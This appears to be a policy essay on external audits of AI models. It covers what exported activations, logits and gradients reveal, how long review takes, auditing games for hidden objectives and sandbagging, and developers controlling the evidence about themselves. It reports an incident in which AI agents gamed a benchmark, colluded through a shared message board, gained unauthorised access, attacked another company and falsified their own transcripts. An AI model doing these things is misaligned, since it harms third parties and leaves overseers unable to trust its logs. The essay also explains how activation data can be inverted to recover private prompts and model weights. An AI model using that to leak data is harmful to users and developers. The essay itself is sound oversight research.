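Dong and colleagues tested four defences, including storing the activations less precisely and adding noise. None stopped the attack that works without the model's weights unless it also made the model much less useful. An audit might tolerate more noise than Dong and colleagues could, because the model does not have to continue its reply from the altered activations. But the noise would also make probes less accurate.

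Limiting the auditor to one token per prompt may not be enough either. *Rep2Text* (2025) describes a way to recover information about a whole prompt from the activations at its last token. Researchers disagree about whether prompts can be reliably recovered from logits. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) say in *GPT, But Backwards* that no existing method can do this from logits or output text alone, while Finlayson and colleagues (2025) say that models trained for this purpose can do it from log-probabilities.

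Given these results, a developer should protect activations from customers' conversations as carefully as the conversations themselves. Averaging over many conversations helps, but it is open to differencing. If an auditor has the average activation over 1,000 conversations, and the average with one of them left out, she can calculate the missing one's activations:

h = 1,000 × (average of all) − 999 × (average of the rest)

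The auditor could then try to recover the text. If she writes her own prompts, she avoids this problem, although she may not want the developer to see them.

### Output sizes for a model with a trillion weights

A hypothetical model can illustrate how a size limit would affect these attacks. It has a trillion weights, 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. For each token, the auditor saves one list of activations per layer. Each weight and each activation takes up two bytes.

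| Output | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One probe direction | 16,384 × 2 bytes | 33 KB |
| Logits for one token | 100,000 × 2 bytes | 200 KB |
| Activations for one token | 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes | 3.3 MB |
| Enough logits to recover the last layer | 16,384 × 200 KB | 3.3 GB |
| All the weights | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| Activations for a million tokens | 1 million × 3.3 MB | 3.3 TB |

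A million tokens is roughly ten novels, so complete activations for even a modest collection of texts would be larger than the model. The gradients of one output with respect to every weight would add another 2 TB.

A 100 MB export limit would let out at most one part in 20,000 of the weights. It would allow about 3,000 probe directions, but complete activations for only 30 tokens. The logits needed to recover the last layer would take up 33 times the limit, and the inputs and outputs needed to calculate an inner matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 weights would take up about 1.1 GB, so the auditor could not export enough of either.

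This would protect the model well against copying, but it would protect users much less. The same 100 MB could hold one layer's activations for about 3,000 tokens, enough for a long private conversation. Dong and colleagues recovered a medical consultation from a single layer's activations.

A size limit also cannot hide short secrets such as the model's width. A probe direction for this model is a list of 16,384 numbers, so anyone who opens the file can find the width by counting them.

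### Grading the outputs

The table below grades eight kinds of output, roughly from least to most risky. The grades are based on the attacks described above and what each file would normally contain, not on tests of a leading model.

| Output | Risk | Possible check | Value to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail verdict | Very low, unless the question is about a secret | Read the question, and count the verdicts | Gives a clear answer, but little for outsiders to examine |
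| Accuracy score | Low, though it may show whether certain texts were in the training data | Limit the number of scores on overlapping texts | Shows how well a method works |
| Plot | Low to medium: may show the number of layers or one unusual conversation | Require a flat image, percentages for depth, and grouped points | Shows where in the model an effect occurs |
| Probe or steering vector | Medium: shows the width, and may switch off refusals | Test its effects, or keep it on the server | Lets others repeat the experiment |
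| Learned features with example texts | Medium to high: examples may contain private, copyrighted or hazardous text | Replace the examples with public text | Can suggest behaviour nobody thought to test for |
| Logits | High in bulk: can reveal the width and last layer | Release only the tokens the test needs | Shows small changes that the written reply may hide |
| Raw activations | High: can reveal prompts and, in bulk, inner weights | Exclude user conversations, and limit layers and tokens | Lets the auditor try new methods later |
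| Gradients | Very high: can contain weights | Keep them on the server | Helps find hidden triggers and inputs that defeat safeguards |

Some of these checks would hardly restrict the auditor. If her test compares the logits for "yes" and "no", she can leave the other 99,998 out of her results. Two logits per prompt cannot reveal a width of 16,384, because Carlini's attack needs more logits per prompt than the width. The developer could also store her steering vector on the server under a name, so that later auditors could use it in their programs without seeing its numbers.

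Learned features need more care because they are usually explained by showing the texts that activate them most strongly, and those texts may come from users or the training data. Public texts would be safer, but they may not contain the rare behaviour that made a feature interesting, such as planning a cyberattack. A trusted reviewer could then read the original texts and write a description, though readers would have to rely on the reviewer's judgement.

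An auditor can use gradients without exporting them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes using them to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and to see which parts of an input most influence its answer. The auditor could calculate the gradients on the server and export only the trigger or a ranking of influential words.

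Working backwards from outputs to prompts can also help an audit. Skapars and colleagues used their method for doing this to find six triggers planted in a model. The same method also recovered 139 tokens of personal information from invented chats, so a reviewer would still have to read any text it produced.

More access does not always make an audit better. Goyal and colleagues compared how much different kinds of access helped auditors with three tasks. When auditors estimated whether small classifiers treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger probe helped more than access to hidden layers. But access to hidden layers was decisive when they tried to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the response to a different input.

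In tests on four language models, access to one hidden layer provided most of the improvement in lie detection. Access to more layers did not always help the probes detect kinds of lies that were missing from their training examples. An auditor might therefore do nearly as well with one layer as with all 100, which would leave the developer with far less to protect.

In all three tasks, the auditor's program could read the activations on the developer's server and return only an estimate or a score. This works best when she has already chosen her test. If she is still looking for a good one, she may need to see the activations, try an idea and look again.

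## Exploratory model research and the time that review takes

How long an open-ended search takes depends mainly on whether someone has to review each result before the auditor sees it. Research data centres and health services can take months to approve a project and weeks to release a table, but they usually let researchers see their own results straight away.

### How long approval and release take

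The Census Bureau decides on a project at a US research data centre within 12 weeks of receiving the application. The researcher can submit the paperwork for her background investigation only after that decision, and the Bureau advises allowing at least three to four months for the investigation. If both stages take about that long, she waits six or seven months. Writing the proposal adds to this, and so can reviews by other agencies that supplied the data. USC's *Proposal Process*, a guide for applicants at the University of Southern California, says the proposal process often takes six months to over a year.

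The review itself takes less time on average than the limits allow. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) covers 16 federal statistical agencies that share one application system. In 2025 they took an average of 53 days to review an application to a single agency, and 129 days when more than one had to agree. Since the system opened in December 2022, the averages are 75 and 115 days, or 196 when an outside body such as a state government also takes part in the decision. These figures exclude applications that researchers withdrew or abandoned. Some agencies paused their reviews in 2025, which pushed some applications past the time limits.

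British services are not much quicker. UK Data Service's *Application turnaround times* says that access takes about three to four months from a complete application, if nobody asks for changes. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) set a deadline of 30 April for applications to OpenSAFELY's first round of studies unrelated to COVID-19 and promised decisions by 31 May, so even people who applied on the last day could wait up to a month.

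Reported review times depend on when a custodian stops the clock. HSC-PBPP's *HSC PBPP Approved Applications with Lay Summaries July 2026* (2026), a list from the panel that approves research on Scottish health records, gives both a total and a "clocked" number of days for each decision. The decision on a trial of heart scans took 19 days in total but 10 on the clock, and the decision on a shingles vaccine study took 40 and 22. Publishing only the clocked figures would make both decisions look nearly twice as fast.

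Releasing results takes less time than approving projects. The Census Bureau advises researchers to allow six weeks, which covers a first review by the centre's administrator, any revisions and a second review by a disclosure officer. Between July 2021 and October 2022, OpenSAFELY's checkers answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven, according to the Bennett Institute. These figures measure the time to a reply, so results that need corrections take longer to release. OpenSAFELY now aims to reply within five working days. The Bennett Institute gives five days as the turnaround at the Office for National Statistics. Genomics England's *How we process your application to import and export data* sets a maximum of seven working days, not counting time spent waiting for the researcher.

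OpenSAFELY's checkers usually need less than half an hour per request, so nearly all of the delay is time spent in a queue. A custodian could shorten the wait by having checkers on duty.

These delays also come at the end of the work. A researcher at a US centre sees her regression results as soon as the regression has run, and an OpenSAFELY researcher can view her tables inside the secure environment before anyone checks them. Across 84 OpenSAFELY projects, many of them unfinished, the median number of release requests was two. A developer would be much stricter than either service if it reviewed every result before its auditor could see it.

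### Auditing games

Researchers use auditing games to practise looking for unknown problems. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that in the most common kind, one group trains a model to have a quirk and to hide it. The quirk might be a secret objective or secret knowledge. The auditor, a person or an AI agent, has to find it, and researchers can measure how much a particular tool helps.

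In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published a game in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team limited to an API did not. This is good evidence that deeper access can help, but the comparison does not show whether the successful team needed the weights, the training data or both.

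*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied the format to models that deliberately do badly in tests. *AuditBench* (2026) turned it into a standard set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users or secretly favouring a country. The models' answers to direct questions do not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools, and did best with tools that use other models to write many varied prompts for the model being audited. Tools for reading the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent.

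The *AuditBench* result weakens the case for white-box access in such searches, at least when an AI agent conducts them. How the models acquired their behaviours also mattered a lot. The agent found the behaviours more easily in models trained on invented documents than in those trained on example conversations, and extra training against confessing made the behaviours harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* adds that nobody knows how well results on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

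### Forty rounds of looking

A hypothetical case shows why exploratory model research takes many rounds. A developer's chatbot secretly favours one bank, and the auditor knows only that something may be wrong.

| Stage | What she needs to see before choosing the next step | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Send varied prompts | Which replies look odd | 8 |
| Compare activations for odd and ordinary replies | Which layers differ | 6 |
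| Look for learned features behind the difference | Which texts activate each feature | 12 |
| Patch and steer | Whether the change alters the advice about banks | 10 |
| Repeat on new prompts | Whether the effect holds up | 4 |

The auditor might first notice that the chatbot mentions savings accounts when nobody has asked about them. She might then find that a feature that responds to savings accounts also responds to one bank's name, which she could not have guessed at the start. Forty rounds is an assumption, and depending on luck, an auditor might need anywhere from ten to several hundred.

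Suppose each round takes her two hours, including the run, and she works eight hours a day. The next table compares the time she needs in two cases. In the first, she can view results at once and only her final report goes through a review, which takes one day. In the second, she has to wait for a review after every round.

| Arrangement | Working days for 40 rounds | In weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate viewing, then one review | 11 | About 2 |
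| Review of one working day per round | 50 | 10 |
| Review of five working days per round | 210 | 42 |
| Review of six weeks per round | 1,210 | 242 |

If each review takes a day, she spends ten days working and 40 waiting. Transluce's team at OpenAI has six weeks on site, which would allow 24 such rounds. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days, enough for four complete rounds if each review took a day, or 24 if they could see results immediately. At the pace the Census Bureau advises for releases, 40 rounds would take more than four and a half years, and the developer would probably have retired the model by then.

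She could save time by submitting several questions together. If she always had four independent questions ready, the work would take 20 days instead of 50 with a one-day review. This would suit the first stage, when she is trying out unrelated prompts. It would help less when she is following a clue, because each answer determines the next question.

### Audits that can be planned in advance

Some audits, such as Goyal and colleagues' three tasks, need only one round on the protected model. The researchers varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of examples she had and the size of her probe.

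In the first task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. With a reasonably large probe, increasing the number of queries from four to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, and averages are more accurate with more answers.

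For the second task, detecting swapped responses, the researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute inputs that reversed the prediction but left the model's confidence about the same. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

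An auditor who saw only the final predictions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries she made. On average, seeing the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer may help because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose. More queries stopped helping after about 100 per model.

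The third task was lie detection in four language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The table gives an auditor's average scores with different resources.

| What the auditor has | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 labelled replies, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 labelled replies, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 labelled replies, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

One hidden layer was therefore worth slightly more than 30 times as many examples. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's, so a rule about access based on one model may not suit another.

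An auditor could write the code for any of these tasks beforehand, so a six-week review would be annoying but would not ruin the audit. The results can also help her negotiate, since a developer that will not release logits for a fairness audit could allow more queries instead. More queries would not make up for manipulated answers, so in that case she should insist on access to the internals.

The experiments provide much less evidence about open-ended searches, because Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers and drew their test inputs in advance. They mention the length of an audit and the freedom to choose new queries in response to earlier ones as resources that future studies could vary.

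Their results also show how a fixed plan can fail. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, where a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. An auditor who submitted only her first probe might report that a model was honest when it had told a kind of lie she had not thought of.

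### Letting auditors look without exporting

The simplest remedy, which research data centres already use, is to let the auditor see her results at once inside the secure environment and review only what she takes out. This protects a model's weights well, because photographing a trillion weights from a screen that shows 5,000 numbers at a time would take 200 million pictures. Short secrets would still be exposed, so the developer would need to vet the auditor and could hide details that her question does not require.

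Custodians disagree about who else may see unreleased results. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* forbids researchers to describe them aloud, share a screen or let someone look over their shoulder. The Census Bureau likewise requires a review before anyone discusses even a sample size outside the centre. Green and colleagues think services should encourage screen sharing within a project team, because it makes researchers more productive and reduces the number of release requests. They argue that a colleague watching a screen cannot explore the data and is very unlikely to identify anyone from a brief view of a record without names.

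That argument is weaker for a model, because a single diagram might reveal a valuable design choice. But an auditor who cannot discuss an odd result with her colleagues loses much of the benefit of seeing it. The developer could solve this by admitting the whole team to the secure environment, including specialists who join calls there only when needed.

### Releasing simple results automatically

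A custodian can also speed up the release of results that reveal very little. The Census Bureau reviews results faster when they show only whether each effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. An economist can then tell her supervisor that higher energy prices reduce investment, without giving a figure. The Bureau strongly discourages releasing intermediate numbers for such conversations, because doing so can limit what she may release later.

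An auditor's program could similarly return yes-or-no answers, such as whether steering a certain layer made the chatbot recommend other banks. If each of 40 rounds produced 100 answers, they would total 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. Once a person had approved the list of questions, software could release the answers immediately and add them to the record of everything the developer has disclosed.

Green and colleagues suggest that researchers could sort their own results, sending routine ones to software or junior staff and unusual ones to experts, though they knew of no service that required this. They also report that some British services used to release intermediate results after a light check and apply the full rules only before publication. Researchers mostly respected this arrangement, but sometimes presented results in public before the full check. The services then tightened the first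 check until they were effectively doing the same review twice. An audit agreement should therefore state what the quick check covers, or the check may gradually grow into a full review.

However quickly they arrive, automatic answers only let the auditor check a guess she already has. They do not show her the odd sentence about savings accounts that would have given her the idea.

### Exploring on another model, or sending an agent

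An auditor can explore a proxy model freely, without review, and then register a single test for the protected model. The auditor registers the test by recording, before the run, the prompts, the code and the result that would count as a finding. This works well for questions such as whether a known kind of lie leaves the same trace in a new model. It would not find the chatbot's bias toward one bank, because the proxy does not have that bias. An earlier version of the protected model might have it, but the developer would have to protect that version too.

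AI agents could do the exploring inside the secure environment. An agent can complete a round in minutes and work through the night. Only its report would leave the environment, so the developer would review one document instead of 40 results. The *AuditBench* agent shows that agents can do this for planted behaviours, but also that an agent may not benefit from a tool that works well on its own.

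Agents can also be inconsistent. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an automated auditor elicits from a model can depend on the context it receives. An auditor should therefore run several agents with different instructions and compare their reports. She should also be able to check the evidence behind each report. If an agent writes that the chatbot favours a bank, for example, she needs to be able to read the chatbot's replies and rerun the test. The Hugging Face investigators had a low opinion of their own agents' judgement, so if the agents find nothing, that is weak reassurance.

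A developer could combine these remedies. Agents could search widely, the auditor could follow up the agents' best leads with immediate viewing, and reviewers could spend their time on the final report. The main burden would be vetting and supervising the people who do this viewing.

### Whether slow review improves the research

Slow review benefits researchers by forcing them to plan. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), a proposal has to describe the equations the researcher will estimate and justify every dataset she requests. It also includes a timetable of tasks for each year of the project, which typically lasts three to five years. This planning makes her less likely to discover in the third year that her data cannot answer the question. The Bennett Institute says it designed OpenSAFELY to encourage scientific rigour.

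For a model auditor, the strongest reason to plan is the risk of false alarms. Suppose she runs 40 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks alarming is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. If she reports only the alarming one, she accuses the developer of something that is not there. A registered test on new prompts reduces the chance to 5%, and a developer would find it much harder to dismiss the result.

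However, a plan can only cover what someone has already thought of. In an auditing game, the auditor has to find a behaviour she cannot name beforehand, so she could not have registered a test for it. Green and colleagues make a related point about statistics: rules designed around one finished paper at the end are based on the assumption that research is more linear than it normally is.

Plans also become restrictive when changing them is slow. The Census Bureau generally grants extra time only for reasons outside the researcher's control, such as illness. Green and colleagues observe that researchers are most likely to stray outside their approved topic where changing it is cumbersome. An auditor with permission to study flattery might notice that the chatbot plants errors in computer code. If investigating this required a new twelve-week approval, she would have to choose between ignoring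 the problem and breaking her agreement.

The auditor most needs freedom to explore while she is deciding what to claim. Planning matters most later, when she makes the claim. An audit agreement could let her explore any safety problem inside the secure environment without a plan, then require a registered test before she publishes a finding as established. It should also let her report a serious observation immediately, labelled as untested, because a dangerous behaviour may do harm while she waits for the test.

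## When the custodian is the party being audited

Even an auditor who is free to explore depends on the developer, which holds the model, the logs and the machines. Statistical offices and health services have similar power over researchers, but an unwelcome result usually does them little harm.

That changes when the research is about the custodian's own work. OpenSAFELY's ban on results that identify a general practice helps keep doctors' trust, but it means a researcher who found a practice neglecting its diabetic patients could not name it. The Australian Bureau of Statistics answered criticism of TableBuilder partly by citing protections it had not disclosed. In both cases the public had to rely on the service to judge itself, though neither is evidence of bad faith.

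In every AI audit, the developer is both the custodian and the party being audited. It can influence the result by choosing the questions, supplying the wrong material, reading the test beforehand, delaying, withholding results as confidential or controlling the final report. Some of these can happen by accident.

### Half of Facebook's users go missing

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg promoted a plan to give academics data on how people used links on Facebook. The company supplied the data through a body called Social Science One. *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* describes the dataset, which covered every web address that people had shared publicly at least 100 times since the start of 2017. The dataset gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions for each address, broken down by users' age, gender, country and political identity.

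On 10 September 2021 Facebook announced that the American figures left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its US users. By then researchers had spent two years using the data in many studies, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

Leaving out a random half of the users would have had little effect on most averages, but the dataset kept only the politically engaged half, who behave differently from others. Suppose 6% of them click on a false story, compared with 2% of everyone else. If the two groups are the same size, the true rate is 4%, but the dataset would show 6%. A larger sample of the same data would give the same wrong answer. The dataset contained only totals for each link, so researchers could not count the users and notice that half were missing.

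Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error when he compared the dataset with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August, and the two did not match. Engadget reports that Facebook blamed a technical error and told researchers that the data for other countries were accurate. A technical error is plausible, because the mistake probably made Americans on Facebook look more political than they were, which would have done little to help the company. But nobody outside Facebook could have found the mistake without a second source of data.

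### Real records that give a false picture

A dishonest custodian can mislead an auditor without inventing anything. Suppose a bank has decided 2,000 loan applications, and an auditor asks for 1,000 of the records to check whether the bank treats men and women equally.

| | Men approved | Men refused | Women approved | Women refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
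| Records given to the auditor | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The bank approved 60% of men and 40% of women, but the records it gave the auditor, all of them real, show 50% for both. The overall approval rate is 50% in both the bank's full data and the sample, so comparing the sample with the bank's published total would not reveal the manipulation. The auditor could prevent it by drawing a random sample herself from a complete list that the bank had fixed before it knew what she was looking for.

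This is a form of fairwashing, the manipulation of evidence in a fairness audit. Goyal and colleagues cite several papers showing that an audited company can do this, and conclude that auditors should test the evidence as well as the model. A developer can also answer queries with a different model from the one it sells. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that developers have a commercial reason to do so, because the version that performs best for customers may not do best in an audit. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. The auditor would still need proof that the identifier belonged to the model that ran.

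### A feed that changed during the experiment

Around the 2020 US presidential election, the company now called Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months, while a comparison group kept the usual algorithmic feed. The change had no significant effect on users' political polarisation. Meta did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the papers, but its own staff worked on the studies and controlled the raw data.

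Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta. An outsider who does not know what data a company keeps cannot easily ask for them, even if she is free to write up the results.

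In 2024 another group of researchers pointed out in *Science* that Meta had changed the usual feed during the experiment. Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison group saw an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. Meta had announced such measures publicly, and the result may well be right for those three months, but it is much weaker evidence about the algorithm Meta normally uses. An AI developer could create the same problem by adding a temporary safeguard during an audit, even for good reasons.

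### Seeing the test in advance

A developer that reads an auditor's code before running it also learns what the test is. Bucknall and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and the emission controls worked less well on the road. Bucknall and colleagues think Volkswagen might not have managed this without such detailed knowledge of the test.

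An AI developer would not need such clever software, because it runs the model and usually knows when the model is being tested. Suppose an auditor plans to measure what share of dangerous requests a safety filter catches. A developer that knew this could set the filter to block almost everything. The filter would score close to 100%, and the auditor would not see that it also blocked many harmless requests unless she measured that too.

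Developers can reasonably reply that they know their own models best. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept this benefit of collaboration, but argue that a developer could provide much of it by telling the auditor more about the model. The auditor might waste some time rediscovering known problems, but they think independence is worth that. She could also describe her general method to the developer and keep the actual prompts secret.

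### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented recent case of a developer acting as custodian of the evidence about itself. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out the investigation's terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

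OpenAI's agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which they try to break into software through a specified flaw. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

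On 29 July the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was sensible, and the answer was yes, but it also shifted some attention from the models to a benchmark.

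The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were adequate. METR had recently proposed that outside investigations should also cover root causes. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that much happened outside that period. Agents left their first message on 12 May and gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant it was. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. To its credit,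 OpenAI published these facts, but the outside researchers were not there to check them.

### How the missing transcripts came to light

The researchers worked mainly from the messages on the board and from transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice.

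| Visit | Data | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts, and the full set of board messages late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with explanations from staff | A test showed that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | Nearly complete for the agreed dates |

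To test the transcripts, the researchers picked 100 board messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied the larger set, in which the researchers could trace 99 of 100 random messages.

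The larger set changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, by making a command appear to return something it had not. They found at least 96 cases, all small experiments. Even an honest developer could therefore hand over logs that its models have altered. A custodian of medical records does not have this problem, since patients cannot rewrite the database.

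Like Giglietto, the researchers found the gap by comparing two sources. They had told OpenAI on 3 August that the data might be incomplete, and offered either to wait for more or to publish with a clear warning. OpenAI first chose publication with a warning, because collecting everything would take much longer. It later changed its mind, which is good evidence that it was not trying to hide the missing transcripts. But the quality of the investigation depended on a decision that OpenAI could have made differently.

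The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the attack, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is easy to defend, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do something worse in other circumstances.

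Wijk and colleagues read the transcripts with help from agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind most of the other attackers. These agents often accepted the excuses in the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out deliberate deception. The researchers took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. The investigation therefore relied on the audited company for both its evidence and its main tool.

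The two published accounts agree on the outline of the attack but differ on some points. OpenAI says an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked. OpenAI used the outside investigation when it wrote its report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication.

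### Who decides what the public reads

The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI used its right to redact and limited the public version to 30, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This statement is useful because OpenAI had agreed to let the researchers say whether important information was missing.

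Wijk and colleagues also admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement in drafting and editing the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a developer can evidently influence a report without censoring it.

METR and Redwood worked under stricter terms in an overlapping exercise, which tested OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. They gave the company a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the testers have not checked the fixes.

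Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Both had publicly promised them editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions, but it would keep a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

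Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI covers a less obvious form of control. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to its announcement, quoted by thezvi. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not what it was.

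Delay seems to have done little damage in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI returned each draft in one to five days, and the report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account and a week after the researchers submitted their first version based on the larger dataset. A developer about to release a model could do much more harm by taking several weeks over its redactions.

### What developers may fairly keep secret

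Many of the secrets are valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that learned eight months of a rival's improvements could therefore train an equally good model with roughly half the computing power.

Some redactions protect outsiders as well. Wijk and colleagues left out a few search terms because the terms named companies whose connection to the incident was not yet public, and few people would object to that.

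Other redactions are harder to judge. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved, which might help a competitor but could also help explain why the agents attacked another company. The limit of 30 quotations is harder to justify as a defence against copying, because another 70 short passages would be far too little text to train a rival model. A passage might still reveal something, such as an agent's computing power, so OpenAI would need to give a reason for withholding each one.

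Developers can also use claims of confidentiality to hide things that do not deserve protection. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may keep training data secret to avoid liability for copyright infringement. A general right to withhold "confidential" material would cover that data as well as the model weights.

### Letting a public authority decide

Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluators have little bargaining power while audits are voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse without penalty. The law can change this by giving that decision to someone other than the developer.

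Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a researcher who wants data from a very large online platform applies to a national regulator. The platform may ask the regulator to amend the request only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide access, and the regulator decides. This protects trade secrets without giving the company a veto. But the article covers research into the risks of large platforms and search engines, and creates no general right to examine AI models.

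The EU's AI Act is closer to what a model auditor needs. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, rather than leaving the developer to choose its own examiners. An outside auditor who suspects a problem still has no right of access under this article and would have to persuade the Commission to act.

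American rules are weaker. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues say the Hugging Face attack did not count as one because the law defines them narrowly. They add that some federal bills would require audits of leading AI companies. Those companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

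A legal power to demand access would help most with the choice of questions and with outright refusals. It would help less with incomplete data, since an unwilling company can comply without explaining anything. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had assembled the datasets. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could reverse the imbalance and put a model's security at risk.

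### Separate referees and levels of assurance

A narrower remedy would be to appoint a confidentiality referee whom neither side could dismiss during the audit. The referee would read the full report and allow a proposed redaction only if the developer could name the secret and explain how disclosing it would cause harm. If OpenAI wanted to remove the 31st quotation, for example, it would have to say what that passage revealed. The auditor could publish how many redactions the referee had allowed and on what grounds. This would not help with evidence the auditor never received, and it would add one more person who knows the secrets. It might also be hard to find someone with enough technical knowledge and no ties to either side.

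*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit use one of four AI Assurance Levels to state how far readers can rely on it. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the paper says levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

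The Hugging Face investigation does not fit neatly into one level. The researchers saw more than 1,000 private transcripts and tested whether they were complete, which goes some way towards level 2. But they examined a single incident over dates that OpenAI chose, and had to trust the company on several points, including that nobody had edited the transcripts.

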